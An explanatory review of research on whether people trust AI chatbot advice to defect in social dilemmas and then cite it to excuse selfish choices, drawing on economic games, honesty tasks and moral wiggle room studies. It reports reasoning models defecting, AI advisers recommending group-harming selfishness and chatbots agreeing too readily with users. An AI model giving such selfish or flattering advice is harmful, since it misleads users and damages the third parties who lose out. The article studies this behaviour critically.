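# Trust in apparently rational AI advice and its use to justify uncooperative behaviour

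## How experiments measure cooperation, reliance on advice and excuses

People increasingly ask AI chatbots for advice about money, work and relationships, and some of those questions set the asker's gain against the good of a group. Research on trust in apparently rational AI advice examines whether people believe a chatbot's well-argued case for the selfish choice, act on it, and later cite it to show that they did nothing wrong. Li and Shirado (2025) raised this possibility in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, after having language models play a set of economic games. No people took part in those experiments, so evidence about people must come mostly from behavioural economics and the psychology of advice.

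Researchers measure cooperation, honesty and advice-taking with separate tasks, and a result from one task may not hold for another. For example, a person can think highly of an adviser but ignore its advice, or follow the advice and feel as guilty as they would have without it.

### Social dilemmas and the games that model them

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not contributing, but everyone is worse off if nobody contributes. Researchers study these dilemmas with economic games. *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), describes such games as simplified models of real interactions that keep only the critical features. In a public goods game, players can put money into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally among everyone, including those who put nothing in. Li and Shirado used a four-player version in which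 each player has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them, and the pot doubles before the split.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

If all four players contribute, the pot of 400 becomes 800 and everyone leaves with 200. If nobody contributes, everyone leaves with the original 100. If only one player holds back, that player keeps 100 and receives a quarter of 600, for a total of 250, while the three contributors get 150 each. In every case, 100 points put in the pot become 200, and only 50 of those return to the giver. A player who keeps the points therefore ends up with 50 more, whatever the others do, but each of the other three ends up with 50 less, so the group as a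 whole loses 100. Researchers call contributing "cooperating" and keeping the points "defecting".

The dilemma exists only if the multiplier is larger than one, so that contributing helps the group, and smaller than the number of players, so that players get back less from their own contribution than they put in.

In game theory, as Thielmann and colleagues explain, a rational player is one who can rank the possible outcomes and acts to get the ones they prefer. Those preferences need not be selfish, so someone who cares about the group total and contributes to raise it by 100 is acting rationally. Advice that it is rational to defect and keep the points therefore follows from the table only if the player cares about nobody's points but their own and the game lasts a single round. When the same people play repeatedly, contributing now may keep the others contributing later, so even a selfish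 player may do better by cooperating for a while.

The prisoner's dilemma is a similar game for two players. In Li and Shirado's version, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the keeper ends with 300 and the giver with nothing. In the dictator game, only one player makes a decision, dividing 100 points between themselves and a partner who starts with zero. People might contribute to a public pot because they hope others will too, but that hope cannot explain why a dictator gives, so the dictator game is a cleaner measure of generosity.

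In costly punishment games, players also decide whether to punish others for their conduct. In the second-party version, two players start with 100 points each, and each can give the other 50, which is doubled. If only one gives, the giver is left with 50 points and the partner has 200. The giver may then pay to remove 30 points from the partner. In the third-party version, a bystander sees one player take points from another, so that the taker gains 30 and the victim loses 50. The bystander may then pay to remove 30 points from the taker. Punishing defectors helps to sustain cooperation, but the punisher alone bears the cost, so punishment is itself a social dilemma. These games are also useful for studying excuses, because the number of points an onlooker will spend to punish someone is a measure of blame.

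Most of these studies are incentivised experiments, in which participants' choices determine real payments. Thielmann and colleagues explain that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but in a paid game people must give up money to appear more generous than they are. The difference between what people say and what they do is particularly important in studies of AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice above a human's, yet their donations to charity did not differ from those of people who had received no advice.

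### Lying about a die

Some of the evidence most relevant to AI advice comes from a die-rolling task that tests honesty. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) ran it with students in Zurich for *Lies in Disguise*. Each student rolled a die in private and typed in the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room, so they could not tell whether a particular student had lied.

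A fair die shows each number a sixth of the time, so the researchers could compare the actual reports with the pattern expected if everyone were honest. From the difference, they estimated that 39% of first-time participants were honest, about 20% lied as profitably as they could, and roughly another 20% lied without claiming the maximum. The estimate of honesty assumes only that nobody lies in order to earn nothing. Everyone who reports a 6, which pays nothing, is then honest. Since honest people roll a 6 one time in six, the honest share is six times the share of 6s. An honest share of 39% therefore corresponds to 6s making up about 6.5% of reports, compared with 16.7% if everyone were honest.

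Later experiments usually pay more for every higher number. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), which used the task to test AI-written advice, offered from £0.50 for a 1 up to £3 for a 6 and paid a random tenth of participants. Honest reports average 3.5, so a group whose average is reliably higher includes people who lied.

The average does not show how many people lied. A group would average 4.0 if one person in five claimed a 6 regardless of the roll, or if three in five added a single point to any roll below 6. The share of 6s would be about 33% in the first case and 27% in the second, so reporting it alongside the average helps to separate them, although neither measure shows which individuals lied.

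Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also built ready excuses into their design. They encouraged students to roll several times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, while reminding them on every screen that only the first roll counted. A student could then report a number that had come up, but on a later roll. Researchers use the term moral wiggle room for features like this, which let a person act selfishly while still appearing fair. Advice could be another such feature.

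The die-rolling task is decent evidence about whether people bend rules for money, but weaker evidence about whether they stop cooperating with a group. A lie in the standard task costs the experimenter money, whereas a defector in a public goods game takes points from three other players. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi changed the rules so that a lie reduced another participant's pay, lying fell, but only slightly.

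### From a first answer to a final one

The standard way to measure the influence of advice is the judge–advisor procedure. A participant gives a first answer, receives advice, and gives a final answer. Because the first answer is on record, the researcher can see how far the person moved. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

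In a public goods game that allows partial contributions, a player might plan to contribute 80 points, receive an AI system's recommendation of 20, and end up contributing 50. The weight of advice is then (50 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80) = 0.5, because the player moved halfway from the plan to the recommendation. A player who stayed at 80 would score 0, and one who moved to 20 would score 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.38 for advice from an enterprise AI system in a forecasting experiment.

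An average of 0.38 could come from everyone moving 38% of the way towards the advice, or from 38 people in a hundred adopting it completely and 62 ignoring it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, reanalysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge–advisor studies with a model that separates declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. This distinction matters for selfish advice because a few people who stop cooperating entirely are a different problem from a whole group that contributes slightly less.

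Many choices have only two options, as in Li and Shirado's all-or-nothing game, so the weight of advice can only be 0 or 1. Researchers then measure what share of the people whose first answer differed from the advice changed it to match. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this measure for yes-or-no predictions and also asked for confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice, which detects changes in confidence too small to change the answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) replaced the single piece of advice with a conversation of up to five minutes, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

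A simpler measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. It can badly overstate the advice's influence, because people may have given the same answer without it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had about 300 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI system. Final answers agreed with the system 73% of the time. When participants had committed to a first answer and the system then recommended the opposite, they switched 35% of the time.

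Asking participants for a first answer may itself change how they treat the advice. Spillner and colleagues asked only half of their participants for one, and that half accepted wrong advice more often. Earlier work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found the opposite. In a social dilemma, people who have just declared an intention to contribute may also feel bound by it or feel watched. Researchers can instead skip the first answer, randomly assign people to receive advice or not, and compare the groups, as Leib and colleagues did with the die. This gives a clean estimate of the average effect but cannot show which individuals the advice influenced.

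### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust here means a person's belief that an adviser is competent and well-meaning. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Under both definitions trust is a state of mind, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision follows the advice, which researchers measure from behaviour.

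Reported trust and reliance on advice are only loosely connected. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, which means it shared about 6% of its variation (0.25 squared) with each. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons why people follow a system, such as saving time, reducing their workload or avoiding risk. When the advice is selfish, money is a further reason. A player may have a low opinion of a chatbot and still follow its recommendation because that option pays 50 points more. The level of trust people report in AI systems is therefore a poor guide to whether they will defect on such a system's advice.

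Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, or that one's own information gives good reason to reject. It is easy to measure when the questions have correct answers. Spillner and colleagues made their system give wrong advice in four of fifteen cases and counted how often people followed it. Jones and colleagues used questions about physics, probability and logic. They found that people who got no feedback on their answers were about as open to an assistant that had always been wrong as to one that had always been right, with persuasion rates of 48% and 38% respectively.

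Researchers seldom have a correct answer against which to score a moral choice. If an AI system advises a player in the four-person game to keep the 100 points, following the advice earns the player 50 points more than contributing them would, but leaves the group as a whole with 100 points fewer. Whether following it counts as overreliance depends on whether the researcher judges the advice by the player's earnings or the group's, and the payoffs don't determine which standard is right. The die-rolling task is a little easier to score because the instructions say which number to report, so advice to inflate it is advice to break a rule. Even there, the advice is sound if the only aim is to earn more.

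Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that ethical judgements lack clear benchmarks. They propose judging reliance in such areas by its outcomes, such as whether users reached their goals and maintained their well-being, if necessary days or weeks later. This seems sensible for career advice, but it does not settle whether reliance was appropriate in a social dilemma, where the defector may reach their goals and maintain their well-being while the other three players bear the loss.

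Experiments can also use the person's own values as the standard for advice. Park and colleagues had 121 participants fill in a values questionnaire and then showed them everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values, the second recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third argued from the participant's values to the opposite option. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the third adviser most often, in 40% of selections. This does not measure reliance, because they were choosing advisers rather than acting on advice. It does show that agreeing with an argument's values is separate from agreeing with its recommendation, a difference that an experiment will miss if it records only the final choice. Park and colleagues also point out that the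 same value can support different actions, so a values questionnaire cannot fully determine what advice would have been right for someone.

Studies of cooperation are probably easiest to defend when they openly state their standard for judging reliance on advice. For example, "the advice lowered contributions by 15 points" is a finding about behaviour, but calling this overreliance adds a judgement about what people should have done.

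### Measuring an excuse

Moral cover is the use of advice, or of another's involvement, to make a selfish or dishonest act seem justified to oneself or to others. None of the measures described so far detects it, because the choice looks the same whatever the player's reason. A player who reads an argument for defecting and then keeps the points may have found the argument convincing, taken it as a sign that most people defect, or not thought about it much. The player may also have wanted to keep the points from the start and welcomed an excuse.

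Measures of reliance are weakest where advice might provide the most moral cover. If a player has already decided to defect when the AI system recommends defection, the first answer equals the advice. The weight of advice is then undefined, because its denominator is zero, and there is no switch to count. Yet the advice may have done much to ease the player's conscience. Advice could also change behaviour by providing cover to people who were tempted to defect but held back by guilt. Experiments therefore have to measure separately whether players use the advice as an excuse and whether they defect.

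Researchers mostly measure the excuses people make to themselves by asking them. After the die-rolling task, Leib and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how guilty they felt and how justifiable it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. Another scale divided responsibility between participant and adviser, from 0 (participant fully responsible) through 50 (responsibility shared equally) to 100 (adviser fully responsible). If advice serves as an excuse, people who received it should report less guilt or assign some of the responsibility to the adviser.

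These ratings need to be read cautiously because participants gave them after the decision and, as Leib and colleagues warn, may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done. Reporting guilt also has no effect on a participant's pay, unlike a choice in a paid game. Comparing the guilt of defectors who received advice with that of defectors who did not can also mislead. If the advice persuades some reluctant people to defect, the first group will contain more people who are prone to guilt, and its average could rise even if the advice slightly eased everyone's conscience. The die-rolling task doesn't allow this comparison, because researchers can't tell who lied and the guilt ratings mix liars with honest people.

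Punishment is a natural way to measure how well AI advice works as an excuse to other people. An experimenter can show onlookers two people who made the same selfish choice, one on an AI system's recommendation and one without advice, and let the onlookers pay to take points from either. If they take 20 points from the unadvised defector and 12 from the advised one, the advice reduced the punishment by 8 points. Because the experimenter holds the choice fixed, differences in who defects cannot distort the result, and because punishing costs money, onlookers have a reason to act on what they really think. The method doesn't measure whether advice excuses defectors in their own eyes, which needs a separate study because a defector may feel entirely excused by advice that doesn't sway onlookers, or may escape punishment and still feel guilty.

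## The concern that reasoned AI advice gives people grounds not to cooperate

Li and Shirado raised this concern in a single paragraph in the ethics section near the end of their paper. The reasoning models in their games had cooperated less than ordinary language models, and Li and Shirado warned that users may defer to recommendations that appear rational, "using them to justify their 'rational' decisions not to cooperate". If enough people did this, choices that benefit one person and harm the group could come to seem normal.

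The concern is strongest where people contribute out of habit or a shared norm rather than calculation. Someone who takes a turn cleaning a shared kitchen seldom works out whether the benefit to them justifies the effort. If a chatbot compares the two and advises that it doesn't, that person has a new argument for not cleaning, from a source with no obvious stake in the kitchen. Their flatmates can get the same argument just as easily.

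For advice to have this effect, four things have to happen:

1. The AI system recommends defecting.
2. The person trusts the recommendation because the system seems to be a capable reasoner.
3. The person follows it, and defects where they would otherwise have cooperated.
4. The person cites the recommendation to justify what they did.

Li and Shirado tested only models, so they inferred the last three links. Their evidence for the first is also indirect, because the models were playing the games rather than advising anyone. They cite an experiment on overreliance by Klingbeil and colleagues for the second link, but nothing for the third and fourth. They also point out that people can cooperate to do harm. The concern therefore applies only to groups whose cooperation is worth having.

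### Whether thinking makes people less generous

Some theoretical support for this concern comes from research on people deciding without advice. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reports ten studies with economic games and finds that people who decided faster cooperated more. The paper's explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that people usually interact with the same partners repeatedly, learn that cooperating usually benefits them, and carry the habit into the laboratory. Given time to think, they notice that an anonymous one-off game is different and that they can keep the money without consequences. AI advice that lays out the payoffs might take the place of this thinking and likewise reduce cooperation.

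A link between speed and generosity does not show that intuition makes people generous. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015) criticised using response times in the 2012 data to draw that conclusion. People also decide quickly when one option seems clearly better to them, so someone keen to contribute may be fast for reasons that have little to do with intuition.

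Experiments that control how long people have to decide are better evidence. In one of the 2012 studies, some students had to choose within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The payoffs worked as in the four-player game described earlier, except that players could contribute any part of their $4. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure, in percentage points of the maximum.

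| Who counts in the analysis | 2012 study | 2017 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The two rows differ because about 66% of the people under time pressure answered too late, while only 7.5% of the others answered too early. Excluding everyone who broke the timing rule removes many slow deciders from the time-pressure group and few people from the other. Slow deciders tend to contribute less, so the people who remain in the time-pressure group look more generous even if the deadline had no effect.

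Counting everyone avoids this bias but can understate a real effect, since most people under time pressure missed the deadline. An effect as large as the second row suggests would probably still have been visible. If the deadline had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34% who met it and left everyone else unchanged, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points, which is above the replication's 95% confidence interval of −2.60 to 1.86.

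The wider literature is only slightly more favourable to the hypothesis. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition, in games where cooperating could not benefit the player. Bouwmeester and colleagues report that for the meta-analysis's time-pressure studies alone, the difference was 1.3 percentage points when all participants were counted. The source of the positive results is also a reason for caution. According to *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), research groups unconnected with the 2012 team ran 12 of the time-manipulation studies in the meta-analysis, and none found that time pressure increased cooperation. The 2018 study did find such an effect, apparently the first independent study to do so.

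Other experiments suggest that quick reactions are not generous in general. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, found that people became more selfish under much harsher time pressure and, in a second experiment, when mentally exhausted. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) compared two social dilemmas. When people decided within five seconds, contributions were 13.5 percentage points higher in one dilemma than in the other, but when they took more than ten seconds, the gap was only 1.4 points. First reactions seem to depend heavily on the situation.

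Deliberation may come to support cooperation as people grow up. In *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026) had 537 Italian-speaking children aged 3 to 10 play games either under time pressure or after a delay. The youngest children were more cooperative and honest when they had to answer quickly. The researchers found no difference by ages 9 to 10, because among the children who had to wait, the older ones were more generous than the younger ones.

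Together, these results make it doubtful that thinking for longer does much to reduce adults' cooperation in one-off games. This removes much of the theoretical support for the concern, though AI advice could still make people more selfish. Someone thinking alone may come up with reasons both to contribute and to keep the money, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's case for keeping it may see only the reasons to keep it.

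### Why selfish advice is easy to argue for

Li and Shirado also draw on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who advised people in social dilemmas not to be too clever. His book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. A simple program called Tit for Tat did well. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's previous move. Many of the more elaborate programs made wrong inferences about what kind of opponent they faced. In passages excerpted by the Plexus Institute, Axelrod says the main problem was programs built to maximise their own score without allowing for how their behaviour would change the other player's.

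An AI adviser could make the same mistake, because the gains from defecting are easier to list than the value of other people's trust. In the four-player game, the adviser can read the 50-point gain directly off the rules. The player's potential loss depends on how the other three will react and how long the group will stay together, which the rules don't specify. Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, to reason before choosing. In the example they give, it clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of cooperating and then of defecting, compared the outcomes, and accounted for uncertainty while maximising self-interest. None of the headings for these steps mentions how the other players might respond later.

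ScienceBlog's news article about the research, *Smarter AI Models May Be Selfish, Worse Team Players*, suggests that an adviser will sound persuasive if it can name five risks of contributing and none of withholding. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that people respond to such lists. Axelrod's tournaments showed that clever selfishness can be a poor strategy, but they did not test whether people would follow advice to adopt it.

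### When defecting is rational

Advice to defect is correct for a selfish player in a single round but may be wrong if the group plays again. A short calculation shows how likely another round must be for cooperating to earn the player more than defecting.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* that the same four people play another, with a fresh 100 points each. Suppose also that everyone contributes until somebody defects, and that after any defection nobody contributes again. A player who always contributes gets 200 points per round. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability *d*, the third with probability *d*², and so on, so the expected total is

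200 + 200*d* + 200*d*² + … = 200/(1 − *d*)

A player who defects in the first round gets 250 points, because the other three still contribute, and 100 in every round after that. The expected total is

250 + 100*d*/(1 − *d*)

Contributing pays at least as well when

200/(1 − *d*) ≥ 250 + 100*d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 200 ≥ 250 − 150*d*, so *d* ≥ 1/3. The defector gains 50 points once and then loses 100 in every later round, so even a short expected future outweighs the gain.

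| Chance of another round (*d*) | Expected number of rounds | Always contribute | Defect from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 250 | 275 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 400 | 350 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,150 |

Flatmates, colleagues and neighbours usually expect to deal with each other many times. Advice that treats their dilemmas as one-off only seems rational, because following it can leave even a completely selfish person worse off.

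The threshold of 1/3 depends on what the others do. If they stop contributing for one round after a defection and then start again, the defector loses 100 points once, and cooperation is rational only when *d* is at least 1/2. A selfish player should defect however long the game lasts if the others will contribute regardless, or if the player expects nobody else to contribute in any round. An uncertain end also matters, because a selfish player has no future contributions to protect in a known last round. Repetition can therefore make cooperation rational for a selfish person, but it doesn't always do so. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) discusses several further complications in real groups, including reputation, misunderstanding and the option to leave.

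In the original experiments, the prompts told the models that "future interaction" was uncertain but gave no probability for it, so the rules did not establish that defecting was the rational choice. When Li and Shirado had the models play ten rounds, groups of reasoning models earned less than groups of ordinary ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledged that careful reasoning could instead lead an AI system to cooperate, which they called "calculated giving". Similarly, in studies of people, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* found no significant difference in cooperation between intuitive and deliberate decisions when cooperating could benefit the player.

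Pointing out future consequences would not correct all selfish advice. A driver who will never see the other motorists again, or a taxpayer who will not get caught, may gain by defecting. Advice to defect is then wrong only if the person cares about the others or about keeping the rule, which an adviser that assumes self-interest leaves out. These cases may be harder for anyone who wants to protect cooperation, because the adviser has calculated the person's own gain correctly.

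### How the four links multiply

The four links form a chain, so the total effect depends on the product of their percentages. The percentages below are invented to show how this works. Both scenarios start with 1,000 people who would have cooperated without advice and who ask an AI system what to do. Each percentage applies to the people who remain after the previous step.

| Invented figures | Scenario A | Scenario B |
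|---|---|---|
| System recommends defecting | 50% | 90% |
| Person trusts the recommendation | 60% | 90% |
| Person follows it and defects | 20% | 2% |
| Person cites it as justification | 50% | 90% |
| People who defect because of the advice | 60 | 16 |
| People who also cite it | 30 | 15 |

In scenario B, three links are very strong, but the advice changes the behaviour of only 16 people in 1,000 because few of those who trust it act on it. Increasing the other three percentages could not raise that number above 20. Evidence that AI systems often recommend defection, or that people trust them, is therefore of little use for estimating the total effect until someone has measured how often people follow the advice.

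Multiplying the percentages also assumes that users who receive selfish advice are as likely to follow it as other users would be. If a tenth of users would follow such advice, but they are mostly the ones whose questions prompt it, multiplying the averages for all users will understate the effect. Someone who asks "How can I get out of contributing?" is probably more likely to receive a case for defecting, and to act on it, than someone who asks what would be fair. But many such people would have defected anyway, and the calculation should not count them as changed by the advice.

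The links need not occur in this order either. People may follow profitable advice without the trust that the second link requires. They may also follow it because they expect to be able to cite it afterwards, so that the fourth link helps to cause the third.

People can also use the advice to justify a selfish choice they would have made anyway. Suppose scenario A also includes another 1,000 people who would have defected regardless of the advice. If the system recommends defecting to 500 of them and 200 of those mention this later, 230 people in total cite AI advice for a selfish choice, although the advice changed the behaviour of only 30 of them. Onlookers can't tell the two groups apart. They may conclude that AI advice is making people selfish, or that defecting has become acceptable, and the second conclusion could affect their own choices.

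### How conditional cooperators could enlarge a small effect

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to do the same. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* describes people with prosocial preferences as mainly conditional cooperators who are particularly sensitive to changes in what they believe others will do. Margoni and colleagues found the pattern in children, who put more candies into a common pot when they expected the other players to put in more. This is a correlation, and it could partly arise because generous children expect others to be generous.

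Conditional cooperators who see contributions fall, or hear others justify defecting, may stop contributing even if they have never consulted an AI system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone in a large group contributes at first, and that AI advice then directly keeps 6% of them from contributing in each round. Suppose also that for every 10 percentage points contributions are below their starting level in one round, conditional cooperators reduce them by another 5 points in the next. The total fall is 6 points in the first round, 9 in the second and 10.5 in the third, and it approaches 12. In general, if each point of decline causes a further *k* points in the next round, and *k* is below 1, the total fall approaches 6/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.8, it would approach 30 points, five times the direct effect.

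The fall grows only if the advice keeps affecting people. If the advice stopped 6% from contributing in the first round only, the fall would shrink to 3 points in the second round and 1.5 in the third. Even with continuing advice, the fall remains small if the direct effect is small. In scenario B, where advice stops about 1.6% of people from contributing, doubling the effect would bring the fall to just over 3 points.

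Li and Shirado found a similar effect among the models they tested. GPT-4o contributed less over time when it was grouped with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. But o1 also contributed slightly more when grouped with GPT-4o, and conditional cooperation among people can likewise raise contributions as well as lower them. With *k* at 0.5, advice that persuaded an extra 6% of a group to contribute in every round would eventually raise contributions by 12 points, provided enough people were not contributing at the start.

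## Three rival accounts of what AI advice does to cooperation

Li and Shirado's concern depends on people trusting an AI system because it seems to reason well. Research on advice and excuses suggests three other possibilities. Any advice might excuse a selfish choice, even if it is badly argued and no matter who gives it. Chatbots might excuse people mainly by agreeing with what they already want to do. Or advice might hardly change these choices, because people have already made up their minds and advisers adapt their advice to suit them.

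These accounts come from research on moral judgements, honesty, personal conflicts and donations to charity, so applying them to social dilemmas takes some guesswork. Still, their practical implications differ. If people defer to good reasoning, building reasoning models that take the group's interests into account would help. If people will use any advice as an excuse, a much less capable chatbot could do the same damage. If the problem is that chatbots agree with users too readily, they need to disagree more often, and if people's preferences are settled, there may be little to fix.

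### Moral wiggle room

The idea that people use advice as an excuse rests on evidence that they become less generous when they can be selfish without looking selfish. The best-known experiment, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), used a dictator game with two options. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the receiver $1, and option B gave each of them $5, so choosing B cost the dictator $1 and gave the receiver $4 more. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% of dictators chose B, the fair option, although they played only once and never learned who the receiver was.

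Other dictators faced the same choice without knowing what it would do to the receiver. They knew that one of two versions of the game applied, with equal probability:

| Option | Dictator gets | Receiver gets in version 1 | Receiver gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Dictators could click a button for free to find out which version they were playing, but 44% did not, and 86% of those chose A. Version 1 has the same payoffs as the original game, but only 37% of dictators playing it chose the fair option, half the share in the original game.

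A simple wish for fair outcomes cannot explain this. A dictator who clicks and then picks whatever is better for the receiver always gives the receiver $5, and earns $5 in version 1 and $6 in version 2, or $5.50 on average. A dictator who picks A without clicking always earns $6, while the receiver gets $3 on average. So by not clicking, the dictator gains an average of 50 cents and the receiver loses an average of $2. When dictators could see the payoffs, 74% turned down the same one-to-four exchange.

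Once a dictator has decided not to look, option A is hard to criticise, because both options now give the receiver an average of $3 and A pays the dictator $1 more. The selfish step was not pressing the button, which is much easier to overlook than knowingly leaving someone with $1. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people had been fair in the original game mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

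Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version they tested, with two dictators and one receiver. The receiver got the unfair split only if both dictators chose it, so either could have guaranteed a fair result. Yet each was much more likely to choose the selfish option than a dictator deciding alone. Everyone knew the payoffs, but each dictator could share the responsibility with the other, much as a person might share it with an adviser.

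Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled out the possibility that some dictators in the hidden-information game left the receiver's payoffs hidden only because they couldn't be bothered to click or did not want to wait. Their dictators opened one of two folders, either to see the payoffs or to leave them hidden, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters also arranged the payments so that they could not tell who had chosen what. Fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%. With only 27 dictators across the three situations, each percentage is based on about nine people, but the result closely matches the original.

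Some people will pay to avoid situations where they ought to be generous. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, offered participants $9 to leave a $10 dictator game without the receiver learning about it, and about a third accepted. A purely selfish player would have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who wanted the receiver to have money could have stayed, kept $9 and given away $1. Leaving makes sense mainly for people who want the money but do not want to refuse anyone.

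Spiekermann, drawing on his work with Weiss, suggests a more charitable reading of the hidden-information result, in which some dictators sincerely believe that fairness requires less of them when they are uncertain about the consequences. They would then be following a lenient rule rather than evading a strict one. The two are difficult to tell apart because people have a motive to find the lenient rule convincing.

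### How people find a rule that suits them

Unlike hidden information, advice leaves the player aware of the consequences of an act. A player who asks a chatbot whether to contribute still knows that defecting leaves each of the other three players 50 points worse off. To work as an excuse, the advice must usually change what the player thinks about the act. Spiekermann similarly distinguishes facts about what an action does from facts about which norms apply to it, and argues that people bend their beliefs about both.

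The economist James Konow tested the second kind of bending in an experiment that Spiekermann describes. Each participant folded ten letters and stuffed them into envelopes. Konow credited dictators with 55 to 75 cents per letter and receivers with 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. Dictators then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, without warning, Konow asked them to divide money between two strangers in the same positions. They had nothing to gain, but they still gave more to the person with the higher credit. Participants who had only divided money between strangers split it equally.

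Some dictators seem to have favoured themselves first and then come to believe in a rule that made this fair. Spiekermann acknowledges that they may instead have sympathised with the stranger who was in their former position.

People also overestimate how many others accept a convenient rule. Bicchieri and Chavez had one player propose how to split $10 with another, who could reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin toss choose between those splits. The coin toss was worth $6.50 to the proposer on average. Among proposers, 81% called the coin toss fair, compared with 51% of receivers. Proposers guessed that 76% of receivers would call it fair.

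A chatbot can easily supply rules of this kind, such as that a flatmate who works longer hours should do less cleaning, or that nobody expects contributions in a one-off game. The user does not have to invent the rule, and can take the chatbot's answer as a sign that other people accept it. Unclear situations leave the most room for this. Research covered in PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* found that people's attention drifts towards tempting information when a situation is ambiguous, and that this shapes the lies they tell.

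When people justify their behaviour self-servingly, they look for reasons to escape a burdensome obligation, but seldom for reasons to take one on. If they use advice as an excuse, selfish advice should therefore affect their behaviour more than generous advice does.

### Any advice can serve as an excuse

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, argue that people accept moral advice because it gets them out of a difficult decision. A dilemma forces a distressing choice between two bad options, and almost any recommendation brings relief. In their experiment, advice influenced people's judgements about as much without an argument as with one, whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser.

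On this account, the argument for a piece of advice matters only after people have followed it. They want to believe that they had good grounds, and they use whatever grounds are available. They can point to a moral adviser's authority, but ChatGPT has less authority, so they tell themselves that its advice was plausible. Krügel and colleagues infer this because participants who followed the advice rated identical wording as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT. If they are right, confidence in an AI system's reasoning can result from following its advice, whereas the concern is that such confidence leads people to follow it. But people may also expect a computer to be logical and rate its advice accordingly, which would produce the same ratings without any rationalisation.

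Leib and colleagues explain why people might particularly welcome advice to break a rule. Someone tempted to lie for money also wants to keep seeing themselves as honest. Advice to lie can ease this conflict by making the lie seem more acceptable, so that they have no need to blame anybody, or by letting them share responsibility with the adviser, even if they still think lying is wrong.

The claim that reasoning makes no difference is probably more convincing for shared responsibility than for justification. People can shift some of the blame by saying "It told me to" even if the adviser gave no argument. A recommendation without reasons may do less to persuade them that keeping the money is fair, although it could still suggest that others keep it too.

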